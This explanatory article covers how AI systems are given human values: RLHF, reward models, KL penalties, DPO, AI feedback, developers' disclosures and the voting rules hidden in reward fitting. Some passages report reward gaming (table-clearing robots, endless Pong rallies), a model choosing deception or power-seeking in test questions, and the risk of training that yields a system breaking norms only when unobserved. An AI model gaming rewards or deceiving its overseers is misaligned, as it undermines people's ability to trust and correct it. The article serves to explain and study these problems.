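# Human Feedback and Training from Scratch as Ways to Give AI Systems Human Values

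## Two ways to give an AI system human values

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with what people intend, prefer and regard as permissible. A developer can ask people to rate the system's answers, vote on rules for it or agree on a joint statement through discussion, and then train the system to fit the result. A developer can also try to do without these human judgments. The system may practise against copies of itself, or earn an automatic reward for results that a computer can check. The developer may also choose the text the system learns from, or build something like a social motive into it before it learns anything.

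These approaches are usually labeled "human feedback" and "training from scratch." Some systems fit both labels and some fit neither, so the labels are not opposites, although they sound like it.

### Why developers train values in instead of writing them down

The obvious plan would be to write the desired values as a formula and have the system maximise it. The standard technique for this is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The rule that computes the reward is the reward function. A chess program, for example, might receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

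This works extremely well for board games. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, points out how much depends on that one line of code. With the two signs swapped, the program would become superhuman at losing at Reversi instead of winning.

Most of what people care about has no ready-made numerical score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer has to compute the robot's reward from its sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function of those readings measures whether the table is clean. A crude substitute is easy to write, such as a reward for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the tabletop, but the robot can then earn the reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

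Driving raises the same difficulty. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely could learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Programmers can add a term to the reward for each such surprise. GIGAFLOW, an earlier driving system they discuss, needed nine individually tuned terms even though driving has a written highway code, and nobody has a comparable list of terms for tact.

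Another problem, which better drafting would not fix, is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes notes that the first seems a good idea and the second a bad one, yet they are the same penalty, because it can be applied only when the lie is detected. He is worried about future agents far more capable than present ones, but the same logic applies to any reward that depends on observation, including one given by human judges, who can mark down only the lies they notice.

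People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define, which makes the project at least partly workable. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training methods combine conflicting judgments, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of defining good behaviour to tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs, which people apply without being able to state them. Developers therefore moved from specifying behaviour to learning how people evaluate it. They show people examples, record which ones people prefer, and fit a function to those choices. Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in under an hour, with 900 comparisons and no formula for a backflip.

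Human feedback always reflects the judgments of particular people, though. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, on the judgments of about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) said they had aligned the model to a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, and did not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that project managers and clients also have influence, because they often decide which values the labellers should favour.

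### The basic terms

A *policy* is the trained system seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. At a yellow light, a driving policy might give braking 80% and carrying on 20%. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the possible actions are all the answers it could write.

The policy is implemented by a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training "from scratch", in the strict sense, starts with random weights, so a driving policy steers and brakes at random before training.

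Language models first go through *pretraining*, the longest stage, in which they learn to predict text. After "crack the egg into a", for example, the model should learn to predict "bowl". The result is a *base model*, which has learned a great deal but has no fixed role. Ouyang and colleagues stress that predicting the next piece of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a question, a base model may well continue with four more, since many web pages are lists of questions. *Post-training* is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or agent, such as further training on example conversations in which each question gets an answer.

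An *outcome reward* is calculated automatically from a result, such as a won game or a correct sum. Rewards can also be based on the judgments of *raters*, people who evaluate a system's outputs, usually by choosing the better of two. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices and use its score as the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or *RLHF*, means training a policy to score well on such a model.

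Any reward is an imperfect stand-in, and a policy that chases it hard enough will find the imperfections. Developers therefore often add a *KL penalty* (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another). It charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference policy. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the objective that Halpern and colleagues give for RLHF comes to this:

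$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $r$ is the reward, and both averages are over answers that $\pi$ produces. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If training finds the exact optimum, $\pi$ multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(\beta r)$, then rescales the results to sum to one.

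For example, suppose the reference policy gives two answers 50% each, and the reward is 1 for answer A and 0 for answer B. The optimal policy picks A 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta = 10$. If raters had only a slight or mistaken preference for A, a weak penalty would lead the policy to pick A almost every time.

For InstructGPT, the reference was an earlier version of the same model, but it can also be a *human anchor*, a policy fitted to recorded human behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues train simulated cars by *self-play*, in which the system learns by interacting with copies of itself, and penalise them for departing from a policy fitted to recordings of real drivers. Human behaviour therefore shapes the result without a rater.

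### Starting point and training signal

A developer decides separately whether training starts from scratch and whether the training signal comes from human feedback. Researchers have built systems with all four combinations of these choices.

The experiments of Christiano and colleagues and the InstructGPT project both used raters. For outcome rewards, the clearest example with a random start is DORA, described in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021). DORA was trained by self-play on Diplomacy, a board game about the control of Europe. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a pretrained counterpart, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a base model to reason using automatic checks on its answers.

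| Starting point | Signal from human raters | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Christiano and colleagues: simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing short video clips | DORA, by Bakhtin and colleagues: Diplomacy, with the game's own score as the reward |
| Model pretrained on human text | InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues: GPT-3, with contractors ranking its answers | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1*: DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rules that check answers and format |

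The popular contrast leaves out the top left cell, where robots learned both from human feedback and from scratch. The cell holds robots and video games but no chatbots, probably because a language model with random weights produces gibberish, and a rater comparing two strings of gibberish has no basis for preferring either.

No person labelled DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, but it began as a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Before it received any reward, it could already draw on whatever human habits of argument and judgment that text contained, so it did not work everything out alone. Of the four, only DORA learned with neither human examples nor human ratings, though people designed its game and the scoring.

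Working systems also combine methods from different cells. Contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT to imitate before anyone ranked its outputs. DeepSeek trained its finished model, R1, with both the automatic checks and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another language model, rather than people, compared pairs of answers to produce the preference data for the helpfulness model, so even the category "signal from human raters" has unclear boundaries.

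Two other routes are not in the table because neither relies on a rater or on a check of the final result. One puts the values into the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. On questions about the situations in those documents, the base model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents.

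The other route builds social motives into the reward function. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) starts from human instincts and describes two candidates. "Sympathy Reward" is positive when the agent thinks that someone it regards as a friend is feeling pleasure, and negative when it thinks the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way in the special case where the friend is thinking about the agent. The proposal is for a kind of AI that does not exist yet, and Byrnes says that writing such a reward function is an unsolved problem.

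### Human-compatible behaviour and endorsed values

"Human values" can refer to two quite different achievements, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

A system is *human-compatible* if it can work with people who follow their usual conventions. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in 1969, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) applies it to AI agents. On this account, a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, sustains itself, and had workable alternatives. For example, driving on the left would work as well as driving on the right, but where everyone else keeps right, each driver has a strong reason to do the same.

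Cornelisse and colleagues say that a trained car should "blend in" with human drivers. They approximate this test by placing the car among replayed recordings of real traffic and counting, among other things, the collisions it causes. This is a rough substitute for a real road because the recorded drivers cannot react, but it does measure how well the car fits in with human drivers, which skill alone does not guarantee. For example, DORA reached superhuman strength at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but its seven-player counterpart did badly when it was the only one of its kind among agents built on human games.

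Whether people would *endorse* a system's values is another matter. The test here is whether they would still approve if they could see what the system was pursuing. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, offer a compact way to keep the two apart. They model norms as constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives, which an action serves to a greater or lesser degree. An agent in situation $s$ then chooses

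$$a^{*}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\; v(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (s,a)\in \mathcal{AR}$$

where $\mathcal{AR}$ is the region of acceptable conduct and $v$ measures how well an action serves the agent's values. Two agents can share the same $\mathcal{AR}$, comply with every norm in it, and still do different things wherever the norms leave a choice, because their $v$ differs. Sileno and Zurek add that an agent can adapt to a group's requirements without endorsing them.

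A fraudster who steals the savings he manages can pass the first test and fail the second. He may be punctual and courteous, return calls and send tidy monthly statements. His clients may find him easy to understand and pleasant to deal with, perhaps more so than an honest adviser with worse manners. He breaks one norm, the law against fraud, but he does so in secret and keeps every convention by which his clients deal with him from day to day.

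The fraudster's good manners help the fraud work. Visible, widely understood norms are easy to check, and Sileno and Zurek suggest that groups use them for this reason to sort insiders from outsiders. Anyone who learns these norms can pass the check. Training that penalises only detected violations could similarly produce a machine that follows norms where violations are visible and breaks them where they are not, which is Byrnes's point about lying.

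The opposite failure is also possible. A conscientious British visitor who drives on the left in France has unobjectionable values but endangers everyone on the road.

The two tests require different evidence. Compatibility can be observed in joint activity, so an experimenter can have the system interact with people, or with recordings of them, and count the failures. Endorsement depends on what the system would do when its interests conflict with other people's, including when nobody is checking, and on whose approval counts. The fall from 45% to 9% that Tice and colleagues report is evidence about endorsement, since their questions describe situations in which deception or seizing power would be advantageous. This evidence is limited because the models only had to choose between two written options, and the fraudster would also choose the right one.

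## How ratings from many people become a training signal

A rater's main job in RLHF is also to choose between written options. A developer collects these choices, fits a reward model to them, and trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The developer can then repeat the cycle with answers from the improved policy.

### Collecting the comparisons

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with the contractors' example answers. They then sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers.

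Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the project's 33,000 prompts yielded between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, since the same answer appears in many of them. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely to judge new ones well. The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

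Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, even though marks out of ten would seem more informative. On their simulated robots, a reward model trained to predict scores also did much worse than one trained to predict which clip was better, even when a program supplied perfectly accurate scores. This was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

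A simple comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. A rater who finds answer A slightly clearer and a rater who finds answer B appalling both record "A".

### Fitting the reward model

The usual way to get from choices back to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y$ to answer $z$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

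$$P(y \succ z)=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

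With thousands of prompts and very few judgments of each pair, nobody can do this calculation pair by pair. The developer trains a network to estimate the scores instead. Ouyang and colleagues used a language model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and replaced its last layer, so that it produced a single number for each prompt and answer instead of predicting text. Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

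$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and the average runs over all the comparisons. The loss is small when the network scores the preferred answer much higher than the other one, and large when it does the reverse. In the 73% example, predicting a gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, and predicting no gap gives 0.69. Predicting a gap of 3, which treats A as almost certain to win, gives 0.86 because the loss is large every time a rater picks B. The average loss is therefore lowest when the network's predictions match the raters' actual split.

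Under the plain formula, the chance that a rater picks the worse answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two answers' scores grows. This is unrealistic, because people sometimes press the wrong button however large the gap is. To account for this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of either choice never goes above 95%.

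Adding 100 to every reward changes none of the predictions, because only the differences between rewards count. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to pick a zero point, and they set it so that the contractors' own example answers scored zero on average. A high reward means that people would probably choose this answer over others, but they may not have found it acceptable, because a rater who dislikes both answers still has to rank them.

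The score is also the same for everybody. A single score is a sensible way to average out mistakes if the 27% who chose B were tired or careless. But if they hold a settled and different view of what a good answer is, the reward model is in effect applying a voting rule that nobody chose.

### Optimising the policy

The policy now trains against the reward model instead of against people. Its objective is the one given earlier, the expected reward minus a KL penalty. From here on, $\lambda$ stands for the penalty's coefficient, which was $1/\beta$ in the earlier formula, so a large $\lambda$ always means a strong penalty. A large $\beta$ can mean a strong or a weak penalty depending on the paper, because Ouyang and colleagues use $\beta$ for the coefficient itself, while Halpern and colleagues use it for the inverse.

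In each round of training, the program draws a prompt, the policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. The program subtracts the penalty from the score and then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a high net score more likely. The InstructGPT project made these adjustments with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), using 31,000 prompts. This stage used no human labels because the reward model had already been trained on people's ratings.

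The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, because without it the policy may give one high-scoring answer every time (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

Answers A and B, with a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, show how much the coefficient $\lambda$ matters. Suppose the reference policy produces A 20% of the time and B 80%, so the odds of A against B are 1 to 4. At the exact optimum, training multiplies those odds by $e^{1/\lambda}$.

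| | Odds multiplied by | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 20% | 80% |
| Strong penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.72 | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| Weak penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 22,026 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

Both policies were trained on the same judgments from the same raters. With the strong penalty, the policy still produces B more often than A, even though most raters prefer A. With the weak penalty, it almost never produces B, although raters chose B more than a quarter of the time. An engineer sets the penalty coefficient, usually by watching test scores, without input from the raters.

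The penalty does not preserve all of the model's earlier abilities. After training against the reward model, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues tried a larger penalty coefficient, which cut the reward substantially but did not restore the lost scores on two of the tests. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training recovered more of the lost performance, but not all of it.

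### The 2017 experiments on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues developed this method before chatbots worked well. They trained the reward model at the same time as the policy, which started from random weights. As the policy's behaviour changed, the program made new one- to two-second video clips of it and sent them to people in pairs.

The researchers took care to make human judgment the only guide. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals part of the goal, so they removed those signals. The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison.

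On eight simulated robotics tasks, robots trained on 700 human comparisons per task came fairly close to the performance of robots trained on the true reward function. A human comparison was 50 to 100 percent as useful as one that a program generated from the true reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, human feedback worked better than the program's. The researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and the raters' judgments of this were more helpful than the hand-written bonus for staying upright in the official reward.

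The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the policy beat a standard algorithm that had access to the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, while the standard algorithm rarely overtook by accident. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds of the game are hard to understand. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between results mean little.

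The raters also had to keep working throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy learned to exploit what it missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. There was no sensible reference policy to keep it close to, because it had started by moving at random. The main protection was new comparisons, which let people mark down strange behaviour once it appeared.

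The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing cost about $25.

### InstructGPT and its 40 contractors

By 2022 researchers had applied the same method to a large language model, and choosing raters required more care. A contractor's political and moral views have little effect on which of two backflips they prefer, but customers' prompts to GPT-3 could be sensitive or controversial.

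Ouyang and colleagues recruited their contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' judgments matched their own, with a loose cutoff of 75%. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. This selection makes sense if the aim is careful work, but it also means that raters had to judge similarly to the researchers before they could influence the model.

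Even so, these contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. That is less disagreement than the 73 to 27 split in the example above. If every pair of answers divided raters 73 to 27, two randomly chosen raters would agree on only 61% of pairs. An agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a typical split of about 84 to 16. Researchers in an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the contractors were not unusually erratic.

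Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

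InstructGPT may have learned only the tastes of the 40 contractors who helped train it and then evaluated it. To check this, the researchers hired a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data and had not gone through the screening. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the original contractors and tested them on the choices of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6% for the contractors left out of training, compared with 72.4% for those included. These results are decent evidence that the method generalises to other people doing the same paid job under similar instructions, but much weaker evidence about the general public.

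The written instructions told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the researchers suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, it said there was no way to accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

A more serious limitation is that InstructGPT mostly learned to do as it was told. During training, contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, an order the researchers reversed for the final evaluation. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for respectful text, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt asked for toxic text. People found InstructGPT far easier to work with, but it was also easier for people with bad aims to use.

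### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs several large networks in memory at once, and its reinforcement learning stage is notoriously hard to get right. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can aim at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes the formula for the model that best solves the RLHF problem and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of that model.

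In symbols, the exact optimum described earlier is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, since computing it would mean adding up a term for every answer the model could possibly write. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else:

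$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The table above shows that this works. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of answer A rose from 20% to 40.5%, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 0.70. The probability of answer B fell from 80% to 59.5%, which gives −0.30. The difference is 1, the reward gap that a 73% preference implies. A developer could therefore have reached this policy without computing a reward, by adjusting the policy's probabilities until they predicted the raters' choices.

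Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

DPO did as well as RLHF with PPO, or better, on sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

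DPO simplifies training but needs the same human comparisons, and it still assumes that one hidden score explains them. In its basic form, it also learns from a fixed batch of comparisons, the arrangement that produced the endless rallies in Pong. A language model has an advantage over those game-playing agents because it starts from a competent reference policy and the loss discourages it from straying. But if a bad habit appears halfway through training, no one marks it down unless the developer stops to collect new comparisons.

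### When an AI model does the rating

Developers can also replace the raters. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an assistant trained to be harmless "without any human feedback labels for harms". People supplied a short list of principles, and an AI model applied them.

In the simplest version, the judging model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle, such as preferring the answer that gives less help to a would-be criminal. It picks an answer, and its choice replaces a human rater's in the dataset. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. A developer can also write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have an AI model score each answer against it. The total can then serve directly as the reward, without comparisons or a Bradley–Terry model.

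Anthropic's researchers wanted to be able to quickly change what they were training for, without collecting new human labels each time. They also wanted to make the rules behind the model's behaviour easier to see, and to train a model that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging them.

People still influence the outcome, but less directly. They write the principles, and the judge is often a model that developers have already trained on human feedback, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, so the tastes of earlier contractors can carry over into its decisions. Forty contractors will probably misread an instruction in different ways, and some of their mistakes will cancel out, but an AI judge may repeat the same mistake across many decisions.

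### What human ratings still do in 2025 and 2026

The leading companies still use human ratings. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model in 2025, Anthropic named RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its training techniques. It also listed data from labelling services and paid contractors.

In the equivalent section for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026, Anthropic describes post-training as aimed at behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, and names neither technique. But the company still reports hiring crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Only the first is rating in the sense used so far. In the other two, people check the model's behaviour or try to make it misbehave, and a developer can use their findings without turning them into a reward.

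The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users report with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The summary also lists synthetic data from other AI models, some of them unreleased. It gives no figure for the preference data and does not separate people's preferences from those of AI judges.

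Google is more explicit about where the preferences come from, but not about how many it uses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" in post-training, along with example instructions and reinforcement learning data. Google uses the same wording in its EU summary for Gemma 4. It also sells the technique to customers. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains that they can tune Gemini models on their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A business that does this adds its own raters' preferences to those of Google's raters.

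OpenAI's public statements are harder to interpret. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists synthetic data and "human-generated text", which could include both contractors' example answers and ordinary web pages. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Contractors, AI judges with rubrics, or automatic checks of answers could have done this grading, and the model's values would come from quite different sources in each case.

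Outside assessors have found the same vagueness. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by a university centre that scores AI developers on openness, marks Google's methods of acquiring data, which include paying people to create or annotate it, as not disclosed. The assessors objected that Google had introduced its list with "for example", which left it unclear whether the list was complete. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "undisclosed".

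An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether people made half of the preference judgments behind a 2026 model or one in ten thousand. The InstructGPT paper, by contrast, gave the number of contractors, how they were chosen and how often they disagreed. Even a published percentage could understate the influence of human ratings, because a developer might use a few thousand careful ones to train or correct an AI judge that then makes millions of decisions.

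## What a reward model does when raters disagree

When raters hold settled views that conflict, fitting one reward to all their choices amounts to applying a voting rule. Researchers can work out which rule by using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

### The voting rule inside the fit

The rule is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. The equivalent *Borda score* for an answer to a prompt is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

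Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for an ideal case with one prompt, unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Under these conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward ranks the answers in the order of their Borda scores. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

The proof is short. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$. Where the loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero. Working out that slope gives, for every answer $y$,

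$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn answer, and drawing $y$ itself counts as a tie. The left side is the Borda score, the rate at which $y$ really wins. The right side is the rate at which the fitted rewards predict that it will win. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$, and it rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, because $\sigma$ is an increasing function. Of any two answers, the one with the higher Borda score must therefore have the higher reward.

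Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, where C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. From best to worst, 60% of the raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score (leaving out ties with itself) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
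| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages gives B the highest reward, 0.31 above A's, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. C's reward is 1.24 below A's. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when the true figure is 40%. No three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the fit gets each somewhat wrong, and this one wrong enough to reverse the order. Training makes the error bigger, because with the weak KL penalty from the earlier example ($\lambda = 0.1$), a reward gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21.

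B is a defensible choice because no rater puts it last, while 40% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Its critics say this rewards blandness. Chatbots' frequent use of phrases like "there are many perspectives on this" may be an example, although the instructions given to raters could have the same effect.

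Developers sometimes change the rule without meaning to. Many collect several judgments of each pair, keep only the majority's verdict, and discard the rest as noise. Fitting a reward to these majority labels produces the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A now comes first, and the 40% who think A is the worst answer no longer affect the result.

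No better formula can remove the need to choose. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
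| 2 | Z | Y | X |

Three respected voting rules elect three different winners from these ballots. The Borda count elects Z, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and then elects X by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, because 12 voters prefer X to Y, 13 prefer Y to Z, and 15 prefer Z to X. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these majorities, X over Y, and elects Y.

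The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks two options using only people's preferences between those two. Such a rule must copy the ranking of one person, a dictator. Every rule without a dictator therefore violates at least one of these conditions. The Borda count violates the last one, which is why C can affect how A and B are ranked against each other.

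Real reward models also fall short of the ideal case, because one network has to score every answer to every prompt with the same weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward model that computes a weighted sum of an answer's features can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may fit some of them badly, including unanimous ones.

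### Near-duplicate answers

If the developer deletes C from the first example, A wins with a Borda score of 0.6 to B's 0.4, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. B had been ahead only because it easily beat C, a worse paraphrase of B. Under the same weak penalty, training now multiplies the odds of A against B by about 58, whereas before it lowered them.

Even adding a duplicate that raters find exactly as good as the original can change the winner. Among the 23 voters, Z wins the Borda count by one point. If a perfect copy of Z is added and voters split evenly between the two, Y wins by 37 points to 36.5. Most voters prefer Y to Z, and the Borda count now credits Y with that majority twice, once against Z and once against the copy.

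Elections rarely have this problem, because a candidate cannot easily appear on the ballot twice. It arises naturally with language models. Raters usually compare answers that developers sampled from a model, and the model may write the same substantive answer in many slightly different ways. The number of versions in the dataset depends on the sampling and is little evidence of what people want.

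In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding a near-duplicate answer to the dataset can substantially change the reward that the standard method fits, however close the copy. They also ran an experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original dataset scored romantic descriptions highest. One trained on the dataset with near-duplicates added scored descriptions of art highest, though the simulated raters' tastes were the same.

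Their fix gives each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two near-copies then split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. In the Paris experiment, adding the duplicates left the average rewards for the three topics about the same.

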